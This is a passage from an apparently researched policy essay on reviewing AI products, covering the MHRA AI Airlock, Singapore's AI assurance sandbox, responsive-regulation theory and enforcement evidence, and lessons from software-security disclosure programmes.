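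The most consistent complaint in phase 2 was that the programme had not yet produced clear guidance for the whole industry, though MHRA had learned a good deal about what that guidance should contain. For example, Safe Summarisation's update plan listed in advance which changes the maker could make and what evidence each needed, and it blocked any change that missed its targets. Companies had called the lack of legal provision for such plans a significant barrier. A draft law providing for them appeared while MHRA was writing its report, but MHRA does not claim that the Airlock led to it.

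Neither evaluation measured whether the products became safer, and the Norwegian inspection trial showed how little good ratings can reveal about outcomes.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

In Singapore, commercial firms did the testing that MHRA left to developers. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. By May it had paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists inaccuracy, breaches of industry rules and harmful content as the risks that interested most participants. Testers usually had to create or adapt test sets because ready-made ones were rarely suitable.

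The applications ranged from a scam checker to a coding assistant. AI Verify Foundation reports that 16 of the 17 were already live, although seven of these were in beta or open only to a limited group. Most of the advice therefore came after the design had become harder to change.

AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a test of a Changi General Hospital application that read colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommended when each patient should return. SoftServe, a consulting company, tested it on about 100 anonymised past reports. The company first checked whether the application had correctly extracted eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and then compared its recommendation with an expert's.

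Sometimes the recommendation was right although the facts behind it were wrong. For example, a patient may need an early follow-up examination both for having many polyps and for having a large one. If the application misses the large polyp, it still gives the correct date. For a patient with only the large polyp, the same mistake could delay the examination dangerously. A reviewer who tested only the final recommendations could pass a system with this fault.

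SoftServe also found that extracting one fact at a time seemed more accurate than extracting them all at once, which gave the hospital a specific change to try. AI Verify Foundation does not report whether the hospital tried it. The scores are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often the application was wrong.

Other published cases also leave out the test results. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes tests of an assistant for money-laundering investigators. The testing firm Resaro spent about 120 hours on the work. It checked 400 case summaries, including 100 in Mandarin and 100 based on deliberately corrupted data, and put 300 questions to the chatbot, some of which asked it to break the rules. The published account gives the test design and computing costs, but not the results.

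One participant did report changing its product. Unique makes a research assistant for bank advisers that searches documents before it answers. Unique's *AI Verify Foundation* reports that about 200 tests showed where the quality of the search affected the answers, so the company adjusted the search and the prompts. It reports no retest, so readers can't tell whether the changes fixed the problem broadly or only in narrow cases. Unique also concedes that the samples were small and that scores were hard to interpret without comparable systems. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes the same difficulty with a customer-service chatbot, where the share of attacks that succeed means little without a normal rate for comparison.

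### The successor's first year

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which does not certify systems. Tests last up to three months and end in a published case study, according to an OECD database entry, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The programme kept the pilot's confidentiality. In AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the organisers tell participants that test results stay between deployer and tester, and that a company can exclude regulators from its project.

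Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to let outside testers look for faults. It also means that a tester may find a serious fault in a live application without any regulator learning of it. The programme cannot require repairs, so it depends on the deployer's willingness to make them.

By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, apparently including the pilot's 17. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists the 13 latest pairs. Changi General Hospital returned with a different application, and Fourtitude returned again with a customer-service chatbot. Their return suggests they found the first round worthwhile. The organisers have not published figures on whether the applications improved.

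Singapore has made more visible progress with testers. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, pilot participants asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system, and for accreditation of testing firms. The government announced an accreditation programme in May 2026. It should help buyers find competent testers, but accreditation does not establish whether a particular application is safe.

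### Evidence of learning, but not of safer products

The Airlock and the Singapore programmes have together worked on about 40 products, a tenth of the number that a reasonably sized trial would need. Their reports contain no comparison with similar developers who received no help, no count of incidents, and no follow-up of the products after the programmes ended. Neither of the Airlock's evaluations measured speed or safety, so they don't show whether it can "help innovators bring high-quality, safe technologies to patients faster", as MHRA official James Pound said it could when the agency announced new funding in April 2026.

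The programmes found faults and weak tests that a pass-fail verdict might have missed, such as correct recommendations based on wrong facts, and gave developers time to work on these problems. These are good reasons to expect some benefit, but it is not known how large it is or whether it would extend to less capable or less willing companies.

Outcome studies with a comparison group are available only for finance. Since 2016, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has run a sandbox in which firms test new products on real customers under supervision. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, used the fact that firms entered in successive groups to estimate the sandbox's effect. They found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about 50%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and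 to obtain patents.

The study did not measure harm to customers. A sandbox firm could attract investors and survive for years while selling unsuitable products. Cornelli and colleagues attribute the extra funding to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the firms, neither of which requires the products to be safer.

### The advantage of being chosen

The extra funding is evidence for the common complaint that regulators running sandboxes give the firms they select an advantage over rivals. Airlock companies reported gains in profile and legitimacy. MHRA's funding announcement quoted the chief executive of TORTUS, giving the company publicity that a competing note-taker could not buy. Singapore advertises this benefit, promising deployers an "opportunity to showcase your effort".

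The organisers reply that a place is not an approval and that everyone can read what the participants learned. The second point has some merit. MHRA's 160-page collection of phase 2 case studies includes the prompt that TORTUS used to detect material outside its product's purpose, so a rival could repeat the measurement. But participants also get months of contact with the staff who advise on the rules, and those staff may come to feel loyal to firms they have helped. Clear guidance for all developers would do more to reduce this advantage. MHRA has made such guidance a priority for phase 3, which has £1.2 million a year until 2029.

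The advantage doesn't mainly go to large companies. Micro and small enterprises submitted 76% of the phase 2 applications, and many of them would struggle to pay for comparable advice. Participants in the pilot described the selection as fair, but MHRA mentions no rejected applicants in its account of the interviews, and they might have disagreed.

When a programme has more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery. This would address much of the complaint about favouritism and give evaluators a comparison group with little extra work. MHRA would lose some control over the mix of products, which matters when it wants several companies to work on one problem, but it could keep most of that control by holding a separate lottery for each problem. Cohorts of five or seven are too small for the first results to prove much. Over several years, however, incident records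 for applicants who won places and those who did not could begin to show whether early advice prevents harm.

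## Choosing between persuasion and punishment: the evidence on responsive regulation

Companies joined the Airlock and the Singapore programmes voluntarily, and neither programme could penalise a company that ignored its advice. A regulator that can impose penalties has to decide when to use them. Some firms will change nothing if it only gives advice, but punishing every fault may make willing firms hostile. Inspectors of factories, nursing homes and tax returns have faced this choice for decades, so most of the evidence comes from their work.

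*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the best-known answer to when regulators should persuade and when they should punish. It advises them to start with persuasion, escalate when a firm does not respond, and return to persuasion once it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite based this advice partly on game theory and partly on watching inspectors at work.

### Why cooperation needs a threat

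Scholz (1984) supplied the game theory in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, starting from two pollution cases in California. In one, the agency let a firm change its production process instead of installing the legally required scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. The change cut emissions further and cost less. In the other, a firm fought a similar rule in court for years, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it as little as it could. Scholz added two imaginary outcomes and put rough yearly figures on all four.

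| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons of pollution cut; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons cut; firm pays $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons cut; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons cut; firm pays $3 million |

Honest firms fear the top right-hand corner, where the firm pays for a cleaner process and the agency then demands the scrubber as well.

If the two sides met only once, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. The firm would evade, because evasion saves it $1 million whatever the agency does. The agency would be strict, because strictness cuts another 25 tons whatever the firm does. They would end up with 75 tons cut at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

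Firms and agencies usually meet again, however. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat, which means that it starts out flexible and then responds each year to what the firm did the year before. The firm's best choice now depends on w, the value today of a dollar that it expects to pay next year. Scholz put w at 0.8 for a typical industrial company. Over the long run, the firm's costs in today's money are:

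Complying every year: 2 / (1 − 0.8) = $10 million

Evading every year: 1 + (3 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = $13 million

Evasion saves $1 million in the first year but costs an extra $1 million in each later year. Evading every other year costs about $11.7 million, so complying is still cheapest.

Scholz also derived the general condition. Let t be the firm's payoff from evading a flexible agency, r its payoff from complying with a flexible one, p from evading a strict one and s from complying with a strict one. All four are negative here because they are costs. A firm does best to comply, even if it has evaded before, when

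w > (t − r) / (r − s) and w > (p − s) / (t − p)

The first fraction grows with a firm's savings from evasion, and the second grows as the penalty for evasion weakens. Both equal 0.5 in the example, below 0.8.

Complying is cheaper for the firm only if the threat of strict treatment is severe and reliable enough. If the agency stayed flexible after every evasion, evading would cost the firm only $5 million in total. If strict treatment raised an evader's yearly cost to $2.2 million instead of $3 million, evading would cost $9.8 million, still less than complying. With the original figures, the agency has to respond to at least 63% of evasions to make complying cheaper.

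Forgiveness also gives firms a reason to reform. A firm that has evaded and wants to reform pays $4 million for one strict year and $2 million in each of the next four, or $12 million in all. Continuing to evade would cost $15 million, so reform is cheaper. But if the agency never relaxed again, reform would cost $20 million, and evasion would be cheaper.

### The enforcement pyramid

The firm in Scholz's model cares only about money. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and followed inspectors around mines and nursing homes, and many of the managers he met did not fit that description. Nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Managers said they agreed because it was the law or because the inspector was right about what residents needed. Other managers cared mainly about profit, and some seemed to shift between these motives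 from day to day.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that tit for tat suits a mix of conscientious and cynical firms. Punishing a conscientious manager at the first fault is insulting and may destroy the goodwill that made the manager conscientious, while never punishing anyone lets cynical firms profit at the expense of honest ones. They cite Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War and reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always try to cheat, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish the cheats was convincing. These percentages are Bowles's impression as an administrator, but his point about the middle group is plausible. Persuasion also takes fewer resources, since a mining inspectorate that prosecutes every fault will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

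*Responsive Regulation* draws the resulting strategy as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the base because most cases should end there. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. A regulator climbs one level when the level below fails and comes back down when the firm cooperates.

The middle levels exist because a very severe penalty is hard to use. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and stations know this. A regulator with several penalties can match each offence with a response that the public would accept. The middle levels also discourage stalling. Firms can gain by haggling over a requirement instead of meeting it, but they gain less if each delay brings a heavier penalty and more inspections.

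Escalation can also apply to a whole industry. Government may first let firms regulate themselves, then require them to write rules that it approves and enforces, and finally impose detailed rules of its own. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is at the lowest level, self-regulation.

Some of Braithwaite's best evidence for combining help with enforcement power concerns disagreements inside firms. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on a repair. They confided more often in friendly inspectors than in those who behaved like police officers, but the information was useful only because the inspectors had the power to insist on repairs. A safety team at an AI company might use an outside reviewer in the same way when its executives want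 to release a model early.

### Comparisons with other ways of regulating

Responsive regulation has been popular with regulators for 30 years, but the evidence that it works better than the alternatives is mixed. Van der Heijden (2020), in *Responsive regulation in practice*, began with 1,012 journal articles and found 30 based on direct observation of how the approach performed. They covered 24 separate cases, 19 of which involved some form of tit for tat. Responsive regulation did better than the alternative in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, either there was no clear difference or the result depended heavily on how officials applied the approach.

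An eight-to-six split is close to what chance would produce. It is also weak evidence of the size of any benefit, because half of the favourable results were not quantified. Many of the studies took place within five years of the change, perhaps before firms and inspectors had got used to it. Van der Heijden fairly sums up the answer as "it depends".

One of the clearest successes appears in Christian's 2017 study of sales tax enforcement in Florida, which van der Heijden counts as a substantial improvement because the state's revenue department collected more tax. Sales tax suits responsive regulation unusually well because businesses file returns repeatedly, the department can measure the result in dollars, and it can start with a reminder and work up to heavier measures. The result is encouraging for regulators in a similar position, but an AI reviewer can't assume its position is similar.

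In another success, local officials in Jiangsu province reversed the recommended order when China introduced new energy-efficiency rules. They began with formal, coercive enforcement, then became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply and how those firms planned to do it. Firms saved more energy. This supports adjusting to a firm's behaviour, but it counts against the idea that persuasion should always come first. Where a rule is new and firms doubt that anyone will enforce it, strict enforcement early on may make later advice more effective.

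The review also found practical problems that the pyramid diagram does not show. Inspectors with more discretion can treat similar firms differently unless they have training and guidance. Firms tend to see inspectors as harsher than they intend to be, and firms that know the rules least may experience escalation as bullying. A regulator should therefore explain the whole escalation sequence to a firm at the start, including what will bring the relationship back to normal.

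### Cooperative inspectors and water pollution

Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, studied American chemical plants that discharged wastewater between 1999 and 2001. They approached 1,003 plants and got complete answers from 215. They scored each plant from 0 to 7 on how cooperative its relationship with its regulator was. A plant earned points if, for example, it said its regulator always treated it fairly, it usually dealt with the same official, or it had never bypassed that official to contact a supervisor.

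Each additional point was associated with about 25% more self-audits, in which a plant checks its own compliance with the discharge limits. The association held in each of the three years and after the researchers controlled for the plant's size, age, inspections and past penalties. They concluded that regulators should be more cooperative.

I would not go that far is how a sceptical inspector might respond, and with some reason.

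Only five of the 215 plants scored 3 or less, and 97% called the relationship generally cooperative. The study therefore compares very friendly relationships with fairly friendly ones and provides almost no evidence about coercion. The score may also reflect the plant more than the regulator, since a well-run plant audits itself often and has few disputes with its regulator. Earnhart and Glicksman ran statistical tests for this problem and did not detect it, but such tests can miss it. The study used the number of audits as its outcome and did not measure pollution, though other research links audits to better compliance.

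Earnhart and Glicksman also report earlier studies with opposite findings. Harrison found that Canadian pulp and paper mills, whose regulators mostly relied on cooperation, broke water pollution limits more often than American ones. Burby found that the American states with the best programmes against soil erosion tended to be highly coercive. But countries and states differ in many ways besides enforcement style, and those differences could also explain these results.

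Burby and Paterson found that cooperation improved compliance much more when a rule set a result to achieve than when it prescribed a particular design. This makes sense, because a firm that must install a specified filter needs little advice, while one that must reach a certain water quality has to work out how. The finding is useful for AI because many requirements for AI systems also set a result. A reviewer can demand that an X-ray tool work on images from portable machines, but nobody can prescribe in advance exactly how to retrain it.

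### Inspectors' attitudes in Australian nursing homes

*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), by Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, compared the attitudes of Australian nursing home inspectors with the homes' later compliance. It used interviews to divide inspection teams into three groups. The first group made its disapproval of a fault plain but treated managers with respect and let the matter drop once they had fixed it, an approach Braithwaite calls reintegrative shaming. The second stigmatised managers as bad people, and the third was tolerant and understanding.

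Compliance improved in homes visited by inspectors who showed disapproval respectfully, and fell by about as much in homes visited by stigmatising inspectors. The change in homes with tolerant inspectors was between the two. Tolerance alone was therefore less effective than respectful disapproval, and a reviewer who explains a serious finding so gently that fixing it sounds optional may be making the same mistake. Inspection style made no difference where the home and the inspectors had no continuing link, which fits Scholz's emphasis on future dealings.

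Nobody assigned the teams at random, so differences between the homes may explain part of the result. For example, *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) found that compliance across 410 homes improved more where inspectors trusted the management, but inspectors also trusted homes less if they were already at risk of poor care. Trust may have helped, or the inspectors may have been good at spotting which homes would improve.

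The same research programme gives little support to the idea that heavier penalties are enough. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed 410 nursing home chief executives and compared their answers with compliance records. Executives who thought inspectors were likely to detect a breach complied somewhat better, but beliefs about the likelihood or severity of punishment made no difference. Regulators had only a narrow range of penalties, so the study can't show how executives would respond to much larger ones. It still suggests that a reviewer with limited money should spend it on better tests before seeking bigger fines.

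### What punishment and inspection achieve

Research on punishing companies is just as inconclusive. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, found 265 studies of legal measures against corporate offending. They sorted the results into 40 combinations of measure, setting and study design, and had enough data to calculate an average effect for 19. Most of these averages showed less offending and some showed more, but few of the reductions were statistically significant. The results for punitive sanctions followed the same pattern. Weaker study designs tended to show larger effects, so the larger effects warrant caution.

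Schell-Busey, one of the co-authors, led a journal version of the review in 2016. It found the most consistent deterrent effect where agencies combined several kinds of measure. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* lists the article as evidence that his approach works. That is partly right, since the finding supports having regulators who can both advise and punish. But an agency can combine inspections, advice and fines without following the pyramid's order, so the finding is little evidence about when to escalate.

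Randomised evidence is stronger on whether inspections help at all. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random and inspected with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but didn't. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injury rates fall by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. They detected no loss of jobs or sales.

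This is good evidence that an outside examination with legal force can prevent harm. It doesn't show whether persuasion or punishment works better, because the comparison group received no inspection. Inspected employers learned about hazards, were ordered to correct them and risked fines, and any of these could have produced the benefit.

The Norwegian trial described earlier comes closer, but its inspectors also gave advice. In a cleaner test, the same inspectors would give similar firms the same advice, and only the consequences for firms that did not act on it would vary.

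### Three objections

Critics have long argued that responsive regulation gives governments an excuse for weak enforcement. Tombs and Whyte (2013), writing about health and safety law in Britain, argued that the theory's language helped to justify fewer inspections and prosecutions. A regulator that has given up the upper levels of the pyramid is no longer following the theory, but it is still a practical problem that politicians find the theory easy to adopt only in part. A reviewer could guard against this by publishing how many applicants ignored its advice and what it did about them. Even Rechtschaffen (2000), who wants deterrence to remain the basis of environmental enforcement, would add more help with compliance, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to.

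In a study of Australian competition law, Christine Parker (2006) described a different problem, which she called the compliance trap. A regulator wants firms to see a breach as wrong, not just as a cost of doing business. Severe penalties can have that effect only if the public and politicians already agree that the conduct is serious. Otherwise, firms see the penalties as unfair and lobby against the regulator, which may retreat to mild settlements that don't persuade anyone the conduct was wrong. Better inspection technique won't solve this. An AI reviewer needs lawmakers to decide beforehand which faults are unacceptable, so that it doesn't have to win that argument with a powerful company during a dispute over one model.

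Political pressure can also push regulators towards strictness. In a blog post on his review, *Responsive regulation (4)*, van der Heijden notes that regulators may face severe criticism when an accident follows a "soft" approach. If they then become strict overnight, trust can collapse. He also cites evidence that formality can backfire past a certain point, and that harsh treatment makes sceptical firms more sceptical. These are reasons to escalate in steps the firm can predict.

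The third objection is that tit for tat does not work when the parties meet only once. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that a firm interested only in profit will then cheat every time. They reply that punishing everyone would cost too much, so regulators should reserve punishment for serious offences and accept that advice will still work on the firms that want to obey the law. This is an uncomfortable compromise for customs fraud, one of their examples.

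A reviewer who can refuse approval is in a better position than a factory inspector. An inspector who finds a fault in a working factory must usually act to stop production. If a system needs approval before release, the applicant must act to get it released, and delay hurts the applicant more than the reviewer. A developer that ignores a finding stays off the market. The threat of refusal is credible even in a single encounter, provided that the reviewer can tell from testing whether a fix is real or narrow. Once the system is on sale, the reviewer, like the inspector, must usually act to stop it.

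### Which conditions hold in AI review

Large AI developers often deal with the same reviewer repeatedly because they release new models every few months. A start-up may not survive to a second review, which matters in Scholz's model because w also includes the chance of another round. If a firm's w would be 0.8 were it certain to survive, a 60% chance of surviving to the next review lowers it to 0.48, below the 0.5 needed to make compliance worthwhile. A reviewer can create more rounds by approving a system for a year at a time, or for a few hospitals at first. This makes conditional approval more useful for a new company than a single decision with no follow-up.

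It is much harder to see whether an AI developer has complied. Scholz assumes that each side learns by the end of the round what the other has done. A reviewer who repeats an old test may never learn that a repair was narrow, and will then reward evasion with more flexibility. If the reviewer responds to every narrow fix it detects, the 63% threshold becomes a minimum detection rate. The fresh retest in the earlier illustration caught 80% of narrow fixes, which would be enough on these figures, while the repeated old test caught none. The true threshold for an AI product depends on how much the developer saves by cutting corners, which the reviewer would have to estimate.

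Reviewers also depend on developers to report faults that tests miss. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar problem, and since 1995 its Audit Policy has reduced penalties for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. An AI reviewer could likewise penalize a fault less when the developer reports it than when an outside tester finds it. The developer should still have to repair the fault, because a tool that misses collapsed lungs endangers patients even if the company reported the problem.

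The American system for frontier models has few usable penalties, with little between a voluntary framework and export controls. The television regulator had a similar problem. The government did use export controls, so the threat was more credible than Ayres and Braithwaite would predict, but they are a poor way to get a company to correct a moderate fault. Reviewers could instead limit the number of users, switch off a risky feature or require closer monitoring, and tighten these restrictions if the fault remains.

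Under tit for tat, the regulator responds only after the firm has evaded once, a further drawback that matters more for some AI systems than for factories. In Scholz's example, that first evasion means 50 fewer tons of pollution cut in one year, which the agency can tolerate. Even one evasion might be unacceptable with a model that could help attackers disable a hospital's computers. The reviewer can still advise the developer patiently, but should do so before the model is released.

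Finally, persuasion works best on applicants who lack knowledge more than willingness to comply. This probably describes many small developers, including some in the Airlock, and fining them for not knowing what the law requires would achieve little. A leading AI company is more likely to understand its model better than the reviewer does and to have commercial reasons to hurry. Advice may still help its engineers, but the executives who decide the release date need a reason to delay it.

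A reviewer often can't tell at first which kind of applicant it has. Starting with a clear explanation is an easy way to find out. If the X-ray company then collects new images and asks sensible questions, it probably lacked knowledge. If it returns with a tool that passes the old cases but fails new ones, the reviewer should ask how that happened before offering more advice. The company may have misunderstood the problem, and another explanation could help. If it knowingly trained on the test images, the next step should be a penalty or a refusal.

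## Telling developers what to fix, and by when: lessons from software security

Software security resembles AI review more closely than factories or nursing homes do. A vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit, is usually in a particular piece of code or setting, so whoever finds it can say exactly where it is. A scanner can often check the next day whether the owner has fixed it. Many programmes have therefore counted the faults they reported, the faults owners fixed, or both, and some researchers have randomly assigned owners to different kinds of notice.

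### The same findings, ignored and then acted on

Infer is a program that Facebook uses to look for errors in source code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how its first deployment failed. Infer ran every night on the company's entire Android codebase and produced a list of likely faults. The Infer team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 faults to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none.

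The team then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues check a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Infer analyzed each change when a developer submitted it and posted comments on any faults the change introduced, usually within about 20 minutes. Developers fixed over 70% of the faults it reported, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed.

Facebook's developers were less surprised than the Infer team. To act on an overnight report, they had to drop their current work and recall old code, which somebody else might have written. A comment during review arrived while the author still remembered the change.

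This was not a controlled experiment. The overnight sample was small, and a new fault may be easier to fix than one that has sat in a working app for years. Facebook also counted a finding as acted on if a code change made the warning disappear, even if the fix was narrow. But these problems are unlikely to explain a rise from almost nothing to 70%. An AI developer that receives findings after its engineers have moved on to the next model will probably act on few of them, as Facebook's developers did with the overnight list.

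Facebook uses a sister tool, Zoncolan, to look for security and privacy faults in the code behind its website. When Zoncolan flags a proposed change, an on-call security engineer checks the warning. If it is right, the engineer blocks the change and helps the author write it securely. Only about a third of Zoncolan's checks ran on new changes, but in six months this stage prevented 211 severe faults, compared with 122 that the tool found in code Facebook had already accepted.

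When one of its most reliable checks finds a fault, Zoncolan sends an explanation of how an attacker could exploit it directly to the code's author. An expert reviews less certain alarms first, because developers who receive many false alarms stop taking them seriously. An AI reviewer could likewise separate the faults it has confirmed from those it only suspects.

### What a notice should contain

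Facebook knew which of its employees had written the code, but outsiders who find a vulnerability must first work out whom to tell. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding reliable contacts at scale as a new challenge for researchers. Notices that reach the owners help, but usually only modestly.

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, became public in April 2014. Three weeks later, hundreds of thousands of servers were still vulnerable. To test whether notifications would lead to more repairs, researchers randomly divided about 4,600 network contacts into two groups. They emailed each contact in one group a list of the vulnerable servers on their network, with a link to repair instructions. Eight days later, 39.5% of those contacts had repaired at least one server, compared with 26.8% of the contacts who had not yet received an email.

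In a follow-up survey, all 17 respondents said they had known about Heartbleed and had already done something about it. Some had missed the servers listed in the notice, and others did not control them directly. The list was probably the most useful part of the notice, since few people needed to hear that Heartbleed was dangerous.

In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) varied the messages. They wrote to thousands of contacts about exposed industrial controls, faulty firewalls and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. Some contacts received a short warning, some a short warning with a link to a web page, and some a full explanation with possible repairs. Others received a warning only if a national computer emergency team passed it on.

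Full explanations sent directly to the network's contact worked best. After two weeks, these contacts were 2.4 times as likely as the control group to have begun repairing faulty firewalls, and three times as likely to have begun repairing industrial controls. But even the best notices led at most 18% of contacts to act, and many of those repaired only some of their machines. None of the notices made a significant difference to the servers used for flooding, whose owners had already received several warnings from others. The advantage of full explanations over short ones also shrank with time and could have been due to chance.

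Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, looked at why so few people act on emails warning them of security faults. They studied more than 24,000 websites that either ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for managing websites, or had left the full history of their source code open to the public, which can expose passwords. The emails linked to a detailed report, so the researchers could see who had opened it.

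Only about one in ten owners of sites with exposed code opened the report, but roughly three-quarters of those who did fixed the fault. Just over a third of the WordPress owners who opened their report did the same. Stock and colleagues suggest that WordPress owners tend to have less technical skill and that many of these sites were barely maintained. Some owners were planning to abandon WordPress anyway, and an update could have broken other parts of a site. A good report helps most when the recipient has the skill and time to use it. People who open a report are also likely to be more conscientious than those who don't, so the reports alone may not have caused all the repairs.

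One group received a friendlier email that left out the technical details and asked for the right person to contact. A larger share of recipients read this email than any other, but it led to no more repairs. Hennig, Veit and colleagues note in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* that findings about senders and wording are often inconsistent, so a reviewer would probably gain little from perfecting its tone.

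A university had more success with a simpler notice. Its system administrators used to receive a weekly report that did not list the vulnerabilities, so they had to look them up. According to Ariana Mirian's slides, published by Never Work in Theory (2023), the new notice covered one vulnerability at a time and listed every affected machine. The share patched rose from 3% to 78%.

| What changed | Fixed without it | Fixed with it |
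|---|---|---|
| Infer reported faults during code review instead of overnight | Almost 0% | Over 70% |
| University notice named one vulnerability and the machines affected | 3% | 78% |
| Email listed servers with Heartbleed (after 8 days) | 26.8% | 39.5% |
| Email warned of exposed source code (after 6 weeks) | 13% | 24% |
| Email warned of outdated WordPress (after 6 weeks) | 14% | 17% |

The rows count different things, so only the two figures within each row are comparable. The two largest improvements happened inside organisations, where the recipients knew the sender and fixing faults was part of their job. Neither came from a randomised experiment, and the university may have chosen a vulnerability that was easy to patch. The last three rows come from randomised experiments in which strangers wrote to people who could ignore them without consequence.

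An applicant in a deployment review is more like Facebook's developers than the owner of a neglected website. It knows who the reviewer is and is waiting for the reply. If the reviewer can refuse the system, the applicant also has a strong reason to act on the findings. So applicants would probably act more often than recipients did in the email experiments. The experiments are more useful as a guide to what a finding should contain. A finding that "performance on some images is inadequate" would leave the X-ray company guessing which images. Its engineers would know where to start if the reviewer told them that the tool missed 30 of 100 collapsed lungs on images from portable machines and gave the results for each model of machine.

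### Google Play adds a deadline

Google's App Security Improvement Program gives developers repair instructions and can stop them from publishing. Google scans every app before accepting it into Google Play, its Android app store, and keeps scanning the apps already there. When it finds a known security fault, it alerts the developer by email and on the website where developers manage their apps. The alert links to a page with repair instructions and usually sets a deadline. For some faults, Google blocks further updates to the app until the developer repairs the fault. The developer uploads the repaired version and checks a few hours later. If the alert is gone, the repair has passed.

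Google lists 26 kinds of fault that developers must fix by a deadline and 12 that lead only to a warning. Many come from shared components, such as advertising software added to apps, so one set of instructions can help many developers, which helps to explain the programme's scale. Technology Decisions' *Google's ASI program has helped secure 275,000 apps* gives an early count of more than 90,000 developers involved. By 2019, according to Android Authority, Google was reporting over 300,000 developers and a million repaired apps.

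Google reports a million repaired apps but not how many it flagged, so nobody outside the company can calculate the share that developers repaired. Some developers would have updated a faulty component anyway, and the total doesn't show how much the instructions and the deadline each contributed. Google could compare repair rates for faults with and without deadlines, but it presumably sets deadlines for the more serious faults, which developers may be more willing to fix. A better test would be to give developers the same instructions and randomly assign them different deadlines.

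Blocking updates puts the most pressure on developers who release often, because they need updates to fix other problems and add features. It has no effect on apps that their developers have abandoned, or on the vulnerable copies already on people's phones. A reviewer of AI systems would face the same limit. The threat of blocking the next version might prompt a chatbot company to fix a problem within weeks, but it would put little pressure on a company that sold a hospital tool once and rarely updates it.

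Hacked websites provide some evidence on combining warnings with help. Browsers and search engines can warn visitors away from a hacked site, which reduces the site's traffic. In a sample of 760,935 hijackings in 2014 and 2015, owners cleaned up 43.4% of sites that received only a warning in search results. They cleaned up 54.6% when there was also a browser warning and an email. Owners whom Google could contact directly cleaned up over 75%, though they may also have been the most attentive.

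About a fifth of the owners got the clean-up wrong and had to go back and forth with Google's reviewers. More than 12% of sites were attacked again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the attacker's code without closing the hole that let the attacker in. So even in software, a system that passes its recheck may still have the original fault.

Google gives developers strikes for breaking its other rules. It lets some of them remove a strike by passing a training course, which is a form of the forgiveness that Scholz's model recommends. Android Developers Blog (2023) reports that the pilot reduced repeat violations but gives no figure, and developers who sign up for training may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. Google also expels developers, and banned 80,000 accounts in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Google cleans house, bans 80,000 developer accounts from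 the Play Store*. Google therefore has steps between advice and expulsion that the US government lacks for frontier models.

### Microsoft's final review

Microsoft built repair into its release process, the Security Development Lifecycle. A 2012 version of Microsoft's *Phase 5* describes a Final Security Review that begins four to six weeks before release, which leaves time to fix what the reviewers find. A security adviser from outside the product team leads the review with the team's help. They re-examine how someone might attack the product, reconsider every security flaw the team had put off fixing, and check the results of the required scanning tools.

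The review can end in three ways:

- The product passes because the team has corrected every problem.
- The product passes with exceptions. The adviser and the team agree on a compromise about requirements the team could not meet, record the remaining problems and correct them in the next release.
- The adviser and the team cannot agree. The adviser can't approve the product, and the team must either meet the requirements or take the dispute to senior executives.

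A team that makes false claims about the review fails at once, and executives hear about it immediately.

The adviser can therefore stop a release, but only until executives decide otherwise. Before they do, the adviser and the team write a joint report on the risk and the business reason for accepting it. Executives can still make a bad decision, but the report makes it much harder for them to claim later that nobody told them about the risk. An AI company could adopt the same rule for disputes between its safety team and the people who want to release a model.

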